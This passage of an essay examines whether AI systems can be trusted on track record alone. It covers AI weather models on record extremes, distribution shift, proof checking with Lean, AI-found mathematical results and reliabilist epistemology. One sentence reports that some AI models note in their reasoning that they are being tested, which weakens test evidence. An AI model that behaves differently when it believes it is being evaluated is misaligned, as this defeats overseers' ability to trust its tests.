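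A network that has learned from past weather might fail when the temperature passes an old record, while a physics-based model has no special reason to, because its equations don't change. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for places where the heat, cold or wind in 2020 went beyond anything in the same month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, counting each grid point and time separately. Three leading learned models had done well on ordinary weather, but on the records they did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model at almost every lead time. The further the heat exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it, "as if they had an implicit ceiling", as Zhang put it in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*.

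Two groups of researchers replied in October 2026 that this test was unfair. The learned models gave a single forecast, and engineers had trained them to minimise the squared error. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 4 either way, while a forecast of 42 averages 8, so training favours 40. If the old record is 41 and a researcher looks only at days that broke it, the forecast was 2 degrees too low on every one of them, even though no other single forecast would have had a lower average squared error across all days. The shortfall grows if the researcher picks out even hotter days.

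Because picking days by their outcomes can mislead, Zhang and colleagues also tested days when the *forecast* broke the record, and the physics-based model still performed better. But this test still compared models that predict an average with one that simulates a single possible future. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to forecasts from both kinds of model, after which the learned models' forecasts usually contained more information about extremes than the physics-based model's.

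Ensembles avoid the problem because they don't have to average the possible outcomes into one forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Records also occurred about as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

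These scores depend on what we accept as the truth, because nobody measures the temperature everywhere on the globe. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analyses, which contained 795,818 heat records for the year. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and at some times of day the physics-based ensemble did better. So they also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned models did better again, but about half of the stations' records were still higher than every forecast in those models' ensembles.

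*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on weather further past the old records. Its most extreme heat threshold was two standard deviations above the record, based on how much that month's maximum usually varies from year to year. At two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 55–62% better for such heat than the physics-based ensemble. However, only 28 cases that extreme occurred, and several may have belonged to the same heat wave. Much of the advantage came from days without extreme heat, because the physics-based ensemble had predicted it about eight times too often. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble by one measure. For extreme wind, the learned models' results were mixed.

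The evidence now favours the learned ensembles for ordinary record heat, but there is very little evidence about how any model performs for heat far beyond the record. A few more years of testing will add only a few more cases of such heat.

### A model that had never seen a strong storm

Researchers can test how a model handles unprecedented weather without waiting for it, by removing the strongest storms from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with a learned model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They left out every example with very low pressure in the tropics, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest kind.

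On everyday weather and weak storms, this version was as accurate as one trained on everything. It also predicted the strong storms' tracks about equally well, but it could not predict their strength. Category 5 storms in these data had pressures below 970 hectopascals, and its forecasts barely went under 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in the output indicated an error. People in the storm's path would have seen a plausible forecast of a moderate Category 3 hurricane.

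They therefore could learn nothing from an excellent average score about the cases that mattered most. A separate score for the strongest storms would be imprecise, because there were only 20 in six years. Even if a model had predicted all 20 correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 14%.

The model did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from its training data. A version trained without strong Atlantic storms could still predict some of them, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in the Pacific. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures are just as low, because they get their energy in a different way. Learning from other regions also makes the studies of record heat harder to interpret. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a temperature that is new for one place may resemble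 training data from elsewhere, so a local record does not always test the model on unfamiliar conditions.

FourCastNet is an older model, and newer ones may extrapolate better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that recent models reproduce how wind and pressure vary together in cyclones, even when the winds they predict are too weak. But a good score on ordinary weather does not show whether a model would pass Sun's test.

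### The asthma rule

A model can also be right about every kind of patient in its test data and still give dangerous advice. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015, when they found the same pattern with a newer kind of readable model.

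More testing would not have helped. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, 5% die in intensive care, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5% for asthmatics. The researchers then test it on another 10,000 patients from the same hospitals, and again 5% of the asthmatics die. The prediction is accurate, and any ceiling on its error is valid. But if the hospital sends asthmatics home because of the prediction, 20% of them will die.

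The hospital would cause this distribution shift by acting on the model. The test measured how patients fared under the care they got, but the hospital needed to know how they would fare with less care. A trial could measure that by sending some patients home at random, but doing so to asthmatics with pneumonia would be unethical.

The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar mistakes that they didn't know to look for. People could spot the problem in the readable rules only if they already knew something about asthma, and others might have taken the asthma rule for a discovery.

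### Top-rated mortgage bonds

Mortgage bond ratings from before 2008 failed for a different reason. Even a huge number of loans can amount to very few independent cases.

Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages and sells bonds that pay out as the borrowers repay. Holders of the safest bond get their money first, so they lose only if more than 20 of the 100 borrowers default. Each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, it is almost impossible for more than 20 borrowers to default. But suppose house prices fall across the country one year in ten, and borrowers default far more often in those years.

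| | Default rate in good years | Default rate in bad years | Average | Chance that the safest bond loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 5% | 5% | 5% | about 1 in 50 million |
| Defaults that follow house prices | 2% | 32% | 5% | about 1 in 10 |

The average default rate is the same in both rows. An analyst who tested only that average would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose the analyst has data on a million loans from nine good years. The data show a default rate of 2% and no sign that defaults come in waves. A run of nine good years happens 39% of the time. All the loans in a given year share one housing market, so the analyst has only nine cases, not a million, for judging what happens when prices fall nationally.

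The rating agencies' models were more elaborate and allowed for some correlation between defaults, but the agencies estimated that correlation largely from years when American house prices were rising. Investors had also come to trust the top rating because of its record on ordinary company bonds, and they extended that trust to a product with hardly any history. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

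The ratings also helped change who got loans. Investors wanted top-rated bonds, so banks wanted more mortgages to put into them. Lenders then accepted borrowers they would once have turned away, so the old default rates described a different group of people.

### When the cases change, or the system does

A distribution shift can happen in a hospital even if nobody acts on a model's predictions. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives several examples. New software may record the same facts in a different format, or richer people may move into a poor neighbourhood and bring different illnesses with them. If a celebrity announces that they have a rare disease, worried people with mild symptoms may fill the waiting room. Each change makes the model's old error rate a worse guide to the next patient. Tests can also differ from ordinary use because some AI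 models now write in their reasoning that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

Learned weather models may be drifting as well. ECMWF's technical advisers noted in October 2025 that AIFS and several similar models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. Zhang and colleagues mention that such models tend to do worse the further the test year is from the training years. That could explain the loss, but so could a year of weather that was hard to forecast.

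The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. But this produces a different model, and the old one's track record doesn't automatically apply to it. Hatherley describes a doctor who gets one diagnosis from a model for a patient and then, after an update, a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same details. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, because adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy.

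An update can cause trouble even if it reduces the number of errors. Suppose the old version misdiagnosed 100 patients in 10,000 and the new one misdiagnoses 80, but 60 of those are patients the old version got right. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version will now check the wrong cases. Hatherley cites experiments in which people working with a model did much worse after an update until they learned the model's new weaknesses.

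Danzig concludes from his comparison of machines with bureaucracies that machines that keep changing need continued assessment. Engineers usually test a machine thoroughly and then accept it, whereas an office keeps assessing its clerks after hiring them, through probation, supervision and audits.

Weather centres can test a new model more easily than hospitals can, because they can quickly run it on an archive of past weather. ECMWF announced a second version of AIFS about a year after the first went into service. ECMWF's *Scorecard* compares the errors of the old and new versions of its single-forecast model, region by region, for forecasts started at the same times, twice a day from January to March 2026. The 180 starting times don't count as 180 independent cases, because the weather on neighbouring days is too similar. Those months are also outside the Atlantic hurricane season, so a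 forecaster in Florida would want a separate test.

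## Checking an answer without following how it was found

A track record shows how reliable a system's answers are in general, so a forecaster can have good reason to rely on a weather model and still get tonight's storm wrong. For some questions, people can check the answer itself instead of relying on the record.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. One way to find them is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, since 83 × 97 is 8,300 − 249, or 8,051.

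A quicker way to find the primes is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The check is the same whether somebody noticed this, did 23 divisions or guessed the two numbers. Even if the answer came from a machine that is usually wrong, the multiplication would be a good reason to believe it.

Finding gets harder much faster than checking does. For a 20-digit number made from two 10-digit primes, dividing by every prime in turn could take more than 400 million divisions, while checking takes about 100 one-digit multiplications and some adding up. (Better ways to factor exist, and nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. The encryption system RSA relies on its being hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, wrote that he had no specific information that AI labs could break systems now in use, but had to take the rumours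 seriously.)

Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

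This check works only for a claim that such a group exists, because a claim that none exists comes with no list of names to look up. Showing that something doesn't exist usually requires a proof, which people then have to check.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Their proof supposes that some maps need five and considers one with the fewest countries. This map can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer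 then verified that none of them could occur in it. The check took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this argument changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through all of it, but their belief in this result depended partly on evidence that a machine worked properly, much as belief in an experimental result does. Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who have a genius called Simon. He at first gives ordinary proofs but later just reports that he has verified a result, and eventually his colleagues accept "Simon says" as a proof.

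Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out whether it is correct, so a new way of checking doesn't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that this kind of reliance wasn't new, because anyone who does a long calculation on paper trusts from past experience that they haven't made a mistake.

Later events favour Detlefsen and Luker. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked part of the proof for a thesis and found a significant error in the part that people had worked out by hand. Appel and Haken later fixed it.

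Mathematicians have now *formalized* the four-colour theorem, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In a formal proof, every step has been checked against the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. Georges Gonthier completed one for the four-colour theorem in 2005. There is more reason to believe this proof than the original, although it is even less surveyable.

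### What a proof checker does

Lean is the proof checker in most of the recent news. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct.

A very small proof shows how Lean works. Lean treats a whole number as either 0 or the number after another whole number, and defines addition by two rules:

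a + 0 = a

a + next(b) = next(a + b)

Since 2 is next(1), the second rule turns 2 + 2 into next(2 + 1), and then into next(next(2 + 0)). The first rule turns that into next(next(2)), which is 4. A program can confirm that each step follows a rule without any information about what numbers are for.

In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks the proof. The proof can come from a person, an AI model or both, and their way of finding it doesn't have to be reliable as long as the kernel is.

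Spelling out every step of a proof can be laborious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a well-known proof that needs a power of n, such as n², to be smaller than 2ⁿ. For n², this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4, so the Lean version has to treat short inputs separately, which people ignore on paper. The proof also uses a step that is very complicated to formalize but so obvious that Fortnow left it out when he wrote up the full argument in 2025.

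Someone who believes a result because Lean accepted it still has to trust Lean's kernel, among other things. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Lean has had a *soundness bug*, an error that could let it accept a false statement. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by running a proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

The formal statement must also match the one people had in mind. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its software never lets customers overdraw their accounts, and a programmer writes in Lean that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below 0. If both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a proof of this even if the software allows every overdraft, because Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the software prevents overdrafts. Gasarch (2026),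 in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers mismatches a more serious worry than bugs in Lean.

A person has to check the match, but this only requires reading the theorem and its definitions, which is much less reading than the proof. Xena recommends further tests when an AI model has written the Lean code. Even so, the code is valuable. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to three retractions, all of papers without Lean code.

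The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). That sounds like the position of Simon's colleagues on Mars, except that Simon gave them nothing to check, whereas anyone can download a Lean proof and run it again.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

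Some recent results need no proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, nearby points always go to different places, and the conjecture was that distant points must then do so too.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map that disproves this in three dimensions. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map takes x, y and z to

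1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the three results are

1. −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

So two different points go to the same place. The remaining check, that the determinant is never zero, takes longer by hand, but it is routine algebra, and the determinant is −2 everywhere.

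In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why nobody would expect to find this map by brute force. For polynomials of this size, the determinant could have more than 1,300 terms, and all of them except the constant must vanish. Each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

At first, people could verify the map without knowing why it worked. Tao's post explains much of the reason, which other mathematicians worked out after the announcement. The map is, in disguise, the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Different pairs of factors can have the same product, as 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6 all equal 30. Similarly, a typical cubic polynomial splits into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways. But someone who already knows roughly what the two parts were can tell which of the three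 is right, so the map sends points that are close together to different outputs.

Part of the map still looks like luck. The argument also requires a certain curved surface to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this with algebra but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

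None of this explains how Claude Fable found the map, but someone who understood the geometry perfectly might never need to know. By contrast, Appel and Haken described how they found their proof of the four-colour theorem, but nobody can take in the whole proof. When Danzig says that people can't comprehend a system's conclusions, he could mean that they don't know how it found an answer or that they don't understand the answer itself. Only the second prevents them from using the answer's ideas elsewhere.

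### A proof that came before the understanding

A counterexample is a single object that people can test. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s, is the claim that something does not exist, so establishing it requires a proof.

The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

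determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

A table with 20 rows gives about 2.4 quintillion products to add or subtract. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that no arrangement of additions and multiplications gives such a shortcut for the permanent.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its AI model Claude, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with n rows the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

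2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 · log n) when the logarithm is to base 2. However large a power we choose in place of 5, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows log n by more than that factor, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof has 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond the standard of a journal. From "what little" he understood so far, both proofs seemed to compress something and then use *diagonalization*, a very old method that constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. He suspected there was an explanation for how they avoid one of the known obstacles to such proofs, but he couldn't yet give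 it.

Experts had understood the theorem's statement for decades, and within a day they had good reason to believe it, but they were only starting to learn why it is true.

### Working backwards to an explanation

Checking every step doesn't supply that understanding, even when a person does it. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours verifying a difficult new proof. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He didn't really understand the result until years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

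Mathematicians are now doing this kind of work on proofs by AI. One of OpenAI's October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that even if some solution satisfies 99% of a set of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% can be as hard as finding the 300 friends. The proof came with Lean code, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood it. His posts, collected under *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), describe how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, then studied the paper with several colleagues, using the model GPT-6 Astra. She had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, but found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. By the end of the month she had given two talks about it and could identify the main new idea, an unusual way of encoding information. She also found parts of the proof that may be useful elsewhere.

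For an earlier result, Anthropic instead offered to pay two computer scientists, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write an explanation of an AI model's idea that people could follow, before anyone announced the result. Readers got an explanation sooner this way, but as Aaronson points out, a company then chooses who explains its discoveries.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video with each 2027 submission so that authors demonstrate their understanding. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people solve important problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them, and such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the key ideas and main difficulties. An author must appear on screen and present, though AI may help with the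 slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC still lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

An author could rehearse an explanation for a video without understanding much of it, and viewers can't interrupt with questions. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reproduces a statement by theory faculty that suggests a harder test for academic job applicants. The statement asks hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to examine how well the candidate understands them, for example at a blackboard.

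### Answers with nothing to multiply

Few results from markets, forecasters and offices can be checked the way the factors of 8,051 can. Checking those factors requires only multiplying them, but a share price depends on profits the company hasn't made yet and on facts that traders keep to themselves. Even a trader who knew the United Airlines bankruptcy story was old could not have calculated what the shares were worth.

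People can compare a forecast with the weather, but only after they have had to decide what to do. Even then, one day's weather is little evidence about whether a probability was right, so they have to go back to testing the system as a whole.

Official judgments can sometimes be checked, but the check may be too expensive or come too late. Investigators settled whether Iraq had mobile laboratories by searching the country, but that was after the invasion. It is much easier to check whether an official applied a written rule correctly, but the rule may be wrong. A proof checker could have confirmed that Mia's debt followed from Robodebt's averaging rule, but the law didn't allow that rule, so the proof would not have shown that she legally owed the money.

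## Whether reliability without understanding justifies belief

Someone who must act on a storm forecast before the storm arrives relies on the forecasting system's track record. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a good track record is enough to justify a belief, starting with eyesight and memory rather than machines.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and not others. His answer, reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, and wishful thinking is not. A four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, even though she has no theory of vision and has never wondered how reliable her eyesight is.

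One success doesn't make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow. An unreliable one may make an equally good cup by luck, but that is no reason to expect another.

According to *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026), reliabilism is still a leading theory of justification, though it has well-known problems, including one about a clairvoyant called Norman.

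### Norman's notebook

Laurence BonJour objected to theories like Goldman's with the case of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day the power leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Goldman's theory seems to imply that this belief is justified. According to *Spectrum Epistemology*, BonJour holds that it is justified only if Norman is aware of what connects it to the truth. Norman isn't aware of this connection, so to him the belief is just a hunch.

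Goldman had an answer to some cases like this. In 1979 he added that a belief is not justified if the person could have used another reliable way of thinking that would have led them to give it up. Norman could have reflected that people who feel sure of something for no reason are often wrong. But Norman's justification then depends partly on what he could work out for himself, which is some of what BonJour wanted.

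Now suppose Norman writes down each hunch about the president before he looks at the news, and after a year 190 out of 200 have proved right. He still has no idea how he does it, but he has a good reason to believe the next one. A hospital that has tested a network on 10,000 confirmed cases is in the same position. BonJour's objection therefore supports asking for evidence that a process is reliable, but not for an explanation of how it works.

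An untested network that happened to be right 99% of the time would be like Norman without the notebook. Goldman and BonJour could disagree about whether believing its results was justified, but a hospital should not use it, because nobody there could tell it from an unreliable one.

### Other people's evidence

The patient has not seen the 10,000 cases. She has her doctor's word that the network is good, and the doctor may only have read a summary. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that ordinary people can't reasonably be expected to assess a model's reliability, because this takes statistical and technical expertise. The developers and the authorities that use the model have to assess it.

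Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this kind of reliance is normal. As Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes, Hardwig said that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too large and he had too little time. Physicists are in the same position. Hardwig's main example was an experiment whose published report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. (He relied on a physicist, William Bugg, to explain it to him, and thanked him in a footnote.)

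If people can know only what they have evidence for themselves, no single author knows the result of that experiment. Hardwig's two solutions were to accept that people can know things through others or to say that only the group knows. *Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that members can share the group's belief, since each can rely on the group.

Either way, a patient doesn't need to understand a network personally to be justified in believing its diagnosis. But Hardwig's example doesn't show that nobody needs to understand it. At least one of the 99 physicists presumably understood each part of the experiment, whereas no one can yet explain most of the steps inside a large network. People do understand the test of the network, however. A statistician can explain why 100 errors in 10,000 cases are good evidence about the next patient, and the doctor and the patient both depend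 on that statistician.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, even if no human could follow all the computations. They list four sources of evidence that it is:

- *Verification and validation.* Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements.
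- *Robustness analysis.* They see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- *A history of successes and failures* with the methods the simulation uses.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Durán and Formanek also brought Goldman's theory closer to BonJour's. Goldman did not require people to show that a reliable process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods used to check a simulation. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the program that chooses the places is faulty, the fault may cause the segregation. Researchers therefore have to check the program and then give reasons for trusting that check. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. Norman has the same problem, because his notebook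 is only as reliable as his newspaper.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three kinds of *reliability indicator*. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

| Indicator | What it covers | Example |
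|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, testing, coding and maintenance | Therac-25, a radiation machine, lacked this: its poorly tested software gave patients overdoses |
| Scientific practice | Whether the algorithm uses accepted concepts and theories, and whether experts helped to build it | BenevolentAI drew on known links between diseases, genes and drugs |
| Acceptance by expert communities | Debate, replication and further experiments | Other doctors warned that baricitinib could leave some patients open to other viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on its use |

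Durán thinks that good technical performance and scientific practice are each necessary but not sufficient. The third indicator, expert acceptance, is evidence of reliability only if the experts would have objected to an unreliable system. Before 2008, many experts accepted the top ratings on mortgage bonds, which proved unreliable.

### A network that sorted faces

In Durán's most interesting case, he thinks high accuracy justifies nothing. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 were of people with no criminal convictions, and the rest were of people wanted by the police or convicted of crimes. The network learned to label each face "criminal" or "non-criminal", and Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time.

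Wu and Zhang's figure of 0.954 is an AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "criminal" photo than to a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. The share of photos it labels correctly also depends on the chosen cut-off. The network had clearly found something in the photos that correlated with the labels, because when Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as a coin toss. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

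Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing, judging from a person's face, that the person is a criminal. He points out that researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. He also calls the network "just a bunch of data analysis", because it has no connection to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime. Learning how the network reaches its labels wouldn't help Wu and Zhang either. If they found that it relied on the curve of the mouth, they would still have no reason to think that the shape of a mouth shows whether someone is a criminal.

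### Does theory bring understanding back in?

A reliabilist can reject the face classifier without asking for a theory of crime. The test showed that the network could tell two sets of photos apart, which is different from telling criminals from other people. If people smiled slightly more in one set, the network could have learned to detect smiles, and the test with random labels would have come out the same way, because random labels have nothing to do with smiles either. The labels are also a poor guide to who has committed a crime, since an uncaught thief would count as a non-criminal.

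Even a network that correctly labelled 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else could be nearly useless when applied to the general public. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16% of those flagged would be criminals. In Wu and Zhang's photos, where about two in five people were "criminals", over 90% of those flagged would be.

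But Durán goes further, writing that Wu and Zhang have no justification "regardless of how accurate their algorithm is" at classifying photos. This is hard to reconcile with his own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. If a network correctly identified criminals for years in every city that tried it, Goldman would have to say that its results justified belief, however unpleasant that might be. Anyone who still refused to believe them for lack of a theory would be asking for understanding after all, though of crime rather than of the network.

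The same demand would count against the farmer, who has a record but no theory. Durán doesn't apply it consistently. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that contains no medical theory and only finds patterns, and he accepts that researchers could come to believe its suggestion after running clinical trials and comparing it with what they know about the disease. A trial can show that a drug helps patients even if nobody knows why.

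So background theory doesn't have to be a separate requirement, but it can help people judge which cases a record covers. Someone who knows how courts and police work can see that Wu and Zhang's labels don't cover uncaught thieves, and someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can see that the pneumonia records don't cover asthmatics at home. Whoever judges the test needs this knowledge, but the person who relies on the result doesn't.

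A track record also justifies beliefs only about what people have tested. Durán mentions Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicted the positions of the planets well but had them moving around the earth. An astronomer could be justified in believing the model's predictions but not in believing that the planets moved that way.

Oh and Jin make this point with two models that always give the same outputs, but only one matches the real structure of what they predict. A scientist who happens to have the matching model, along with a faithful explanation of it, will have a true belief about that structure. But her belief is true by luck, and so isn't knowledge, because with the other model she would have had equally good evidence for a false belief.

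Oh and Jin base this on the principle that evidence cannot justify a true belief if a person could equally have had the same evidence for a false one. Taken literally, the principle would rule out the barometer, because the needle sometimes falls without rain following. A weaker version is enough for their case. Given the barometer's record, rain is more likely when the needle falls, whereas the perfect match with the outputs doesn't favour either structure over the other.

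### Pictures of black holes

Astronomers who photograph black holes can't compare the picture with the real thing. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to work roughly like one dish the size of the earth. The telescopes cover only a small part of that dish's area, and very different pictures fit the data, so the algorithms that make the pictures have to add assumptions about what is likely. The analysis is also slow. The first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 came out in 2019 and used data from 2017, and an image published in 2025 used data from 2021.

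Neural networks could speed this up. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust such networks without being able to explain them if the training examples cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and astronomers keep track of any bias their choices introduce. They must also test the network on something they have already observed by other means. If they use it on anything else, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

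A case from cosmology shows why the training examples matter. A model trained on galaxies from one simulation could estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But it failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and a model trained on those failed on galaxies from the first.

Doboszewski and Elder are most doubtful about PRIMO, a method that learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes and produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. They don't trust the extra detail because it is finer than the telescopes can resolve and no independent method can confirm it. The simulations also assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the 2019 results, which used the same data as PRIMO. If PRIMO's image agrees with the original, that may be partly because one depends on the other.

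PRIMO is not a deep neural network, and its algorithm is less opaque than the others the paper discusses. Yet the paper treats two methods that do use deep networks as less worrying, because astronomers can compare their results with those of slower, established methods. In this case, opacity is a poor guide to which method to trust.

### Which cases count

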